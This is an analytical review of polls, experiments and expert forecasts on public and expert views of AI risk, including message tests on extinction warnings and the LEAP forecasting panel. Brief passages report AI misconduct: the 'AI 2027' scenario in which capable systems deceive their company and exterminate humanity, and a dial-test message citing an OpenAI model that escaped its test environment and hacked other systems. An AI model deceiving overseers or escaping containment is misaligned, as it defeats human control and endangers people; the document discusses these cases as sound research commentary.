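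Numerical answers varied even more. In March the British firm Public First asked 2,052 Americans how likely AI was to make humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June Rethink Priorities asked about extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15% even though the deadline was earlier. Public First had offered six options, and 1% was the third lowest. People with no number in mind often choose an option near the middle of a list, so the many small numbers on Public First's list probably pulled its median down.

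### 4% or 47.9%?

The widest gap was between two polls taken within three months of each other. Rethink Priorities estimated that 4% of American adults thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported that 47.9% of respondents to the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

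| | Rethink Priorities | AIMS |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" | Agree or disagree: "AI is likely to cause human extinction" |
| Possible answers | One of five named causes, or some other cause | Degrees of agreement or disagreement |
| Sample | 2,444 adults from Prolific, an online pool of survey participants | 1,099 adults from several online panels |
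| Date | April 2023 | May to July 2023 |
| Result | Nuclear war 42%, climate change 27%, asteroid 9%, pandemic 8%, AI 4% | 47.9% agreed |

Most of the twelvefold gap comes from differences between the questions the two teams asked. Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain it, because both teams recruited volunteers online and adjusted the results to match the adult population.

We can infer almost nothing about the percentage in one survey from the percentage in the other. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the most likely cause of human extinction and AI the second most likely could agree with the AIMS statement and still pick nuclear war in Rethink's poll. If everyone in the country answered this way, 100% would agree with the AIMS statement and 0% would pick AI in Rethink's poll. Someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly survive, but that AI is the most likely cause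 of extinction if it does happen, could disagree with the AIMS statement and pick AI in Rethink's poll.

But if "likely" means "more likely than not", the nurse has contradicted herself. Humanity can only die out once, so if AI has a better than even chance of being the cause, no other cause can be more likely. On that reading, everyone who agreed with the AIMS statement should have picked AI in Rethink's poll. For the two results to be consistent, most of the 47.9% must have meant something weaker, such as "it could well happen".

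There is good evidence that people use the word this loosely. In a second YouGov poll in April 2023, 1,000 respondents rated nine possible causes of human extinction one at a time. According to AI Impacts, 44% called AI at least "somewhat likely" to end the human race, which ranked it only seventh. Six other causes therefore scored at least 44%, so respondents on average rated three or more causes at least "somewhat likely" (7 × 44% = 308%).

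Rethink's own poll points the same way, with the advantage that the same people answered both kinds of question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 50 years. Since only 4% put AI first, at least 18% of adults took the danger fairly seriously and still thought something else more likely to finish humanity off. (Within ten years, only 9% thought it at least moderately likely.)

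Some of the 47.9% probably came from people who agree with whatever they read. In the same survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The two figures add up to 105.1%, so at least 5% of respondents agreed with both statements. Both could be true, since people could use an obedient AI to kill everyone, but few respondents can have had this in mind. Respondents didn't agree with everything, however. While 72.4% said that AI safety was one of the world's most important issues, only 29.8% said the same of the welfare of AIs. In the experiments on false political claims, the habit of agreeing added between 5 and 15 points. Even if it added 15 here, about a third of respondents would still have agreed for some other reason.

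People could pick only one cause, so AI might have been a very common second choice that the 4% doesn't capture. Rethink's researchers pointed this out when a reader compared their ranking with forecasts taken mainly from the website Metaculus. Rethink also named AI in its list, so the result doesn't show how many people would have thought of AI unprompted. Other surveys have tracked that since 2022.

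The AIMS result suggests that a large minority of Americans in 2023 did not dismiss the idea of extinction from AI. The Rethink result is the better guide to how people compared AI with other dangers, and in it AI came far behind nuclear war.

### Concern without much worry

People who took the danger seriously didn't necessarily think about it much. When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI harming them or society, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. The researchers suggested that "concerned", the word in YouGov's question, can mean that a person is anxious, or only that they think the outcome would be terrible if it happened. They also found that daily worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do net harm than to expecting extinction. This may be because harms such as losing a job are easier to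 imagine.

In Rethink's poll, 48% of people thought AI would do more good than harm, 31% thought it would do more harm than good, and 19% expected about as much of each. This was the poll's most surprising result, because in January only 9% had told Monmouth that AI would do more good than harm, while 41% had expected more harm and 46% an even balance. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in three months, especially toward optimism just after the pause letter. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. It also offered fewer options for people who leaned slightly to one side, so more of them may have chosen the middle. Rethink's finding shows that many Americans were hopeful about AI when a pollster described it neutrally, but it isn't strong enough evidence that optimists were in the majority.

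Rethink also came close to testing for pluralistic ignorance by asking people to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while the real share was about 9%. People slightly overestimated how alarmed others were, the opposite of what happened in the smoke-filled room. This is weak evidence, because the question was about belief rather than worry and people are bad at guessing small percentages. But it doesn't support the idea that Americans in 2023 kept calm because they underestimated how many others saw a danger.

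Rethink repeated its question about daily worry in early June, days after the Statement on AI Risk had made headlines around the world. The share who worried only a little or not at all was 68%, down from 72% in April. But each poll questioned different people, and many respondents may never have heard of the Statement, so the small change doesn't measure how the warning affected people who read it.

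## 2023 to 2026: experiments on what warnings do to beliefs

Since ChatGPT came out, several teams have shown AI warnings to randomly chosen people and compared their answers with those of people who saw no warning. Others have surveyed an audience before and after a warning, which is easier to arrange but harder to interpret.

### The charge of distraction

Many critics of extinction warnings object mainly to their side effects. In June 2023, within a month of the Statement on AI Risk, the editors of the journal *Nature* argued that talk of a future doomsday was hindering work on the harm AI does now. As *Big bang, low bar* reports, they wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week later the *Washington Post* ran an article calling the danger purely hypothetical and quoting critics who thought people who believed in it were obsessed with one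 kind of catastrophe. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also thought the fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, although it didn't rule out catastrophe.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* voiced this complaint before ChatGPT existed. One of them offered a reason, saying that books about superintelligence are full of vivid thought experiments, which make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

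If talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from AI's present harms, people who have just read about it should care less about problems such as biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing.

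Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, the online pool that Rethink Priorities had used. In February participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines.

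| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

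The extinction headlines made people take existential harm a little more seriously, raising their ratings by 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. When the researchers also used a ten-point scale in June, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in February they raised it. Perhaps reading five alarming headlines makes people feel worse about AI in general, as the affect heuristic would predict.

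One result favours the critics. In May the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. The published figures for June imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, and a fall as large as May's is unlikely. But half the participants in May were British and none of those in June were, so a distraction effect among British readers remains possible.

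In June, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They also rated the two about equally on impact, even though existential harm would mean the end of humanity. They may have given lower impact ratings to harms they didn't believe would happen, or felt little difference between large harms and total ones.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of attention to present problems. Her experiments were a weak test of the charge as *Nature*'s editors made it, because participants could rate every harm a ten, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. If an article on extinction replaces one on faulty welfare software, readers never see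 the second article, and asking them about the first can't detect the loss. The experiments also measured beliefs straight after one reading, so they can't show the effect of three years of such headlines. Nor did they test whether ministers or research funders, who have to divide a fixed budget, would be as unaffected as the readers were.

### An evening at Harvard

Longer texts and texts about particular people may have more effect than five headlines, which take only a minute or two to read. For a thesis project, Tabi Ward and her colleagues wrote short stories about deepfakes, harmful chatbots, biased facial recognition and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics about the scale of the problem. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia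 read one story each, and concern rose whichever one they read. The researchers recommend vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. None of the stories was about extinction.

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard a much longer warning at Harvard University. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, for example that language models may be better at understanding human goals because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

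In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the anonymous survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point jump in the median answer makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose between seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from the 40–60% range to the next. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed, 29 went up and six went down.

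The less people had heard about the subject before, the more they moved:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the objections. But the fall among experts comes from two people, and the other eight may have heard nothing new. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before, and that alone would make newcomers look more persuadable.

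Without a control group, it is unclear why the audience's answers shifted. If people had only been picking ranges carelessly, about as many would have gone down as up, and a split of 29 to six is very unlikely to be luck. Something at the event moved them, which may have been the arguments, an hour in a room full of worried people, or a wish to give the answer the speaker obviously wanted. Anonymity reduces that last pressure but doesn't remove it. Separating these causes would have required a second audience, perhaps one that heard that evening's objections presented by a speaker who believed them.

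This audience was also very different from the public. Its median answer on arrival was 50%, ten times what AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023, although the assumption about unimpeded companies explains an unknown part of the difference. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement could rise by at most seven points. It rose to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. About half of those present didn't complete both surveys, and Soares was one of the two researchers evaluating his talk. They surveyed people immediately afterward, so it is unknown whether the newcomers still held their new estimates a month later, which would matter more to a campaigner than the immediate result.

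### Telling people that AI is near

One common explanation for public calm is that the danger seems far away. If so, people should worry more when they are told it is closer. In an article in *The Journal of Politics*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who had run the 2018 survey with Allan Dafoe, tested this for job losses.

In March 2024, a survey experiment randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that, according to experts, advances in AI and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of occupations, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups read a different arrival date for this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation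 and money for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally made no difference to worry or to support for any of these policies, according to the abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but did not differ from it in their views on policy.

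A press release from Menon's university, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), claims that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. Yet it later reports that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that forecast more believable than a claim that AI would replace nurses within two years. That is possible, but a significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 don't prove that the two forecasts had different effects. The effects could be almost equal, with one just reaching statistical significance and the other just missing it.

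Many participants may also have learned little from an early date such as 2030, because the typical respondent in Zhang's 2018 survey already expected highly capable machines by 2028.

People in the experiment became somewhat more worried but still wanted the same policies. This counts against the idea that the public would demand action if it knew how soon experts expect powerful AI. An accountant who thinks software will take her job may oppose a universal basic income, as she always has, because the forecast gives her no new reason to support it. But the experiment was about jobs, so it can't show how people would react to a date for extinction.

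### From belief to action

Campaigners usually want people to sign petitions, write to politicians and turn up at meetings, not just answer a survey differently. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages with these goals in mind and found that warnings of extinction did worst.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to help build public demand for AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously. They plan to win public support by focusing on harms people already care about, and then to press for measures such as independent audits and safety tests before release, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They therefore had a reason to hope that the messages about jobs and children would do well, but little reason to want the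 extinction messages to fail.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans from online panels compared 18 messages about AI in a survey meant to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages were of similar length, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the strongest and the weakest of four randomly chosen messages each time.

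Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. A message's score depends on how often people pick it as strongest and how often as weakest, so a message picked equally often as each scores about zero. Because people have to choose, they can't rate every message highly. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the researchers' own breakdown it was second from last for some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

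Campaigners can't use such scores to work out how many people a message would persuade to act. Suppose that 5 in 100 people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 9 after a message about extinction and 12 after one about jobs. The extinction message nearly doubles the number of signatures, yet it would come last in a comparison of this kind. Participants also only judged the messages and weren't given a petition to sign, and people are often wrong about what would get them to act.

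Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could skew its average. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that themes generally mattered more than style, but extinction might have scored better with other wordings.

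### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so can't feel how fast AI might improve, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for AI, but the explanations can still be checked against the researchers' data.

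The results don't fit well with the idea that people avoid messages that remind them of death. Weapons of mass destruction are as strong a reminder of death as extinction is, but messages about them did better. The children theme also did very well, even though people in the researchers' focus groups repeatedly connected it with Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots.

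The test didn't measure how well people understand exponential growth. Job losses also depend on how fast AI improves, however, and jobs came first.

Personal connection explains more, but only in a loose sense. Messages about children came second among people without children. Messages about jobs and children did best with people over 65 who had adult children. Many of these people must have retired, so they were presumably thinking of their families. The strong result for jobs is at odds with what people said in focus groups, where they rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

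The test can't exclude a simpler explanation, that many people don't think extinction is likely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment rated existential harms as less likely than present ones, even after reading headlines about existential harms. A man who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of his son losing his job would have reason to choose the message about jobs even if he had no fear of death. Researchers could test this by recording each person's estimate first, then checking whether extinction still comes last among those who give it a high probability.

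### Newer tests, and the other side

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial to measure how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. According to a forum post about the trial, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored highest on an index of this willingness, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

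These are index scores, so a 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Their order is still informative, since a different team using another method in another country also found that extinction ranked last. The two tests' results differ more on jobs, which ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. None of the six themes in the American test was about the environment.

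The post's writer, a technology founder who wants safety campaigners to change their approach, thinks people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. That would explain the environmental result fairly well, since residents can go to a council meeting and stop a data centre, but there is no comparable meeting about superintelligence. The writer also contrasts a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk and drew about 300 people, with a petition of more than 1,800 names against one data centre in Pennsylvania. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes far less effort than spending a day at a march.

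Social Change Lab is also trying to help campaigners. Its Manifund application to fund message experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and very little participation in campaigns. Social Change Lab and Seismic both wanted the most effective message for a broad public. Their goals don't make the results wrong, but a small movement needs something different. An extinction message that bores 98 people and leads two to give up their weekends to campaign will come last on average, but it may still be the best way to recruit activists. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to saying this about themselves when they note that early warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community to act.

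Other evidence suggests that warnings can persuade people. Extinction headlines raised belief in the danger in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and many of the Harvard newcomers raised their estimates within about an hour. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study of 100 people in which short explanations of AI risk increased both concern and support for regulation, though the sample was small and its author was arguing for a mass movement. According to the forum post, politicians are an exception, and a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophic risk to win public support for safety measures from over a hundred British parliamentarians.

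Most of this evidence is about people's beliefs or about unusual audiences, so it doesn't directly contradict the two message tests. A warning can make extinction seem more likely and still be a poor way to get signatures. For the general public, the tests are the best evidence so far that campaigns should not begin with extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that campaigns should leave it out.

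A campaign could also mention extinction last. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026 with liberal and conservative men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious concluded that one sequence worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ends with future catastrophe. Without random assignment, the firm couldn't tell how much the last step added to the other two. The middle step was a real event from that summer, so messages written in October 2025 couldn't have included it.

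## 2025 and 2026: the public, experts and forecasters compare possible futures

Most of the experiments with warnings showed people one future and recorded their reaction, whereas forecasting panels ask people to divide 100% between several futures. Someone who gives rapid AI progress a 30% chance has 70% left for slower progress, so she can't agree with both an alarming statement and its opposite, as some poll respondents do. Panels also ask conditional questions, such as how fast the economy would grow if progress were rapid. The answers help separate two disagreements that ordinary polls mix up, one about what AI will be able to do and the other about how that would affect people.

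### A monthly panel and its three scenarios

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it plans to run for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. The institute weights the public group to match the population, but most of its members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they are probably more attentive than the average citizen.

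One LEAP question describes three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. The examples below come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate survey that used the same scenarios.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | It reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | They unload dishwashers in some homes |
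| Moderate | It handles almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | They do the dishes as quickly as people |
| Rapid | It outperforms all freelance software engineers | It finishes years of research in months or days | They can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. They don't specify whether humans survive or stay in charge. Someone could therefore think the rapid scenario is very likely and still hold the continuity view, because they trust governments and companies to cope.

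### The disputed 23%

In its survey, the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. But when it published its first results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* also presented the rapid figure as the experts' own odds.

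Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected first to the list of scenarios. Respondents had no "none of these" option, and even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while users of the forecasting website Metaculus did not expect reliable household robots until mid-2032. Someone who expects AI to stall might take "slow", the lowest option, as the least progress that could reasonably happen, and adjust her other answers upwards.

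One of the LEAP researchers replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The reply answers the complaint that sceptics had nothing to choose, but the list of scenarios could still have influenced their estimates. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves.

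Bouchard's other objection was that a forecast of how people will vote is not a probability. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. LEAP's scoring rule rewards the average of the possible results, so her best answer is

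0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

A colleague who gives rapid progress only a 5% chance, and trusts the panel to the same degree, should answer 14%. So experts who followed the instructions may have given a number well above their own belief. Others, though no one can tell how many, probably overlooked the wording and gave their own belief, as at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing.

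The institute's researchers defended asking what the panel would choose because they can score that forecast in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also pointed out that the report's main findings had other support. But by 2 December 2025 they had corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. As titotal suggested, they could have asked for the probability directly and then added a question that can be scored. The 23% still shows that experts took rapid progress seriously without expecting it, but it is too ambiguous to compare closely with probabilities that people stated directly.

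### Bigger expectations by the spring of 2026

LEAP also asks how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale that the American statistician Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, level 9 is on a par with agriculture, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. The panel answered in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

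Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The shifts were modest, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, but the most popular level among superforecasters changed from "decade" to "century".

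In 2026 experts gave average chances of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good, so the 11% for level 10 could include both human extinction and the end of disease.

All three groups also forecast whether most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance of such agreement at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

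When the institute asked about AI's effects on the United States over the next 20 years, the public was the least hopeful group:

| Expectation | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

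Pew Research Center found a much wider gap in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based on 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to affect the country positively over 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI (51%, compared with 15% of the experts). But similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

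Expert optimism is almost identical in the two surveys, but public optimism is 25 points higher in LEAP than in Pew. Opinion could have changed between the surveys, but the samples probably explain much of the difference. Pew drew its public sample at random, while LEAP's public members are volunteers willing to answer long forecasting surveys. On questions of hope and worry, Pew's figure is the better estimate for the country as a whole.

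Although the public was pessimistic about AI, it predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons in LEAP's first three waves. It also thought a serious accident or attack less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Many people seem to expect AI to make life somewhat worse without becoming powerful enough to change it completely.

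### How much rapid progress adds to the risk

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI helps to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything so deadly could happen.

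Even the 10% is not strictly a p(doom), because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive. The experts also expected large benefits in the same scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. So the same expert can expect rapid progress to lengthen most people's lives and to make mass death five times as likely.

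### Large advances, ordinary growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the American economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published their paper in March 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. Weighting the economists by experience and continent hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for any difference in outlook between people willing to spend that long on AI forecasts and everyone else.

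The economists on average gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%. Yet their median forecast for annual economic growth to 2030 was 2.5%, only slightly above the recent 2.4%. The other groups' median forecasts were almost the same. All the groups expected more growth than most professional forecasters did. Eight of the nine outside forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

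A good part of this apparent contradiction disappears when we look at the scenarios separately. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Weighting these by the average chances of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0% gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5%

The economists' forecasts are therefore consistent with each other. What remains surprising is how little growth they expected even from machines that outperform people at most mental and physical tasks. The forecasts for the middle of the century, if progress to 2030 is rapid, were:

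| Median forecast | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

These would be large changes. An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. About 62% of American adults now work or look for work, and the researchers estimate that AI would account for roughly 10 million of the people who leave the labor force. But the United States had comparable growth, participation and inequality at different times in the twentieth century. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some economists discuss as a possible result of automating nearly all work.

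The economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, because companies had to reorganise their work around them. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, delays in building data centres, trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration. In the rapid scenario, some thought mass job losses, unrest or even existential risk could hold growth back.

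Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical charts in their survey may also have kept people's forecasts too close to past growth. They could have tested this by hiding the charts from a random half of the participants.

The economists' growth forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what powerful AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all because they expected different levels of AI. Differences between economists imagining the same scenario made up 16.1% of the total spread in the forecasts for 2030, while differences over which scenario would occur made up 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16.1% may still reflect disagreement about AI, since two people can read "rapid" and imagine different levels of capability.

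A forecast of 2.5% growth also doesn't imply that extinction is unlikely. Suppose an economist sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and otherwise expects growth close to 2.5%. Her median forecast is still about 2.5%, because the median is the middle of the outcomes she considers possible and extinction affects only the worst tenth.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two long essays from April 2025 set out the reasoning behind such different expectations. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes a fictional American company that builds AI better at programming than its engineers and uses it for AI research. Each generation of AI helps build the next, so years of progress take months.

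The company can check how its systems behave but not what goals they have acquired in training, and the most capable ones eventually deceive it. Competition with China makes it reluctant to stop. In one ending, the company continues and AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In the other, it slows down and regains control of its systems, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

Even when they published the story, several of the writers thought a somewhat later date was more likely. Critics objected that its timeline model assumed acceleration, so it produced early dates from a wide range of starting points. Yudkowsky's warning about the conjunction fallacy also applies to the story, because its vivid details make it more convincing but less probable. This weakens the particular story much more than the general claim that AI could speed up its own development and escape control.

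In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a technology, turning it into products and getting people to use them happen at different speeds. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly.

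Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that a very capable system can do great harm only if people give it access to money, weapons or machinery, and that people can limit that access with audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

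One objection is that the feedback loop in *AI 2027* takes place inside a few AI companies that adopt their own tools at once, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, wouldn't delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that research has its own bottlenecks, such as experiments that need time and contact with the real world. Their argument about power has a similar weakness, because companies and armies under pressure from rivals may grant access even when withholding it would be safer.

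The two sides found a fair amount of agreement in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI will look like a normal technology until something like AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. They still disagree about whether it is likely to arrive that soon.

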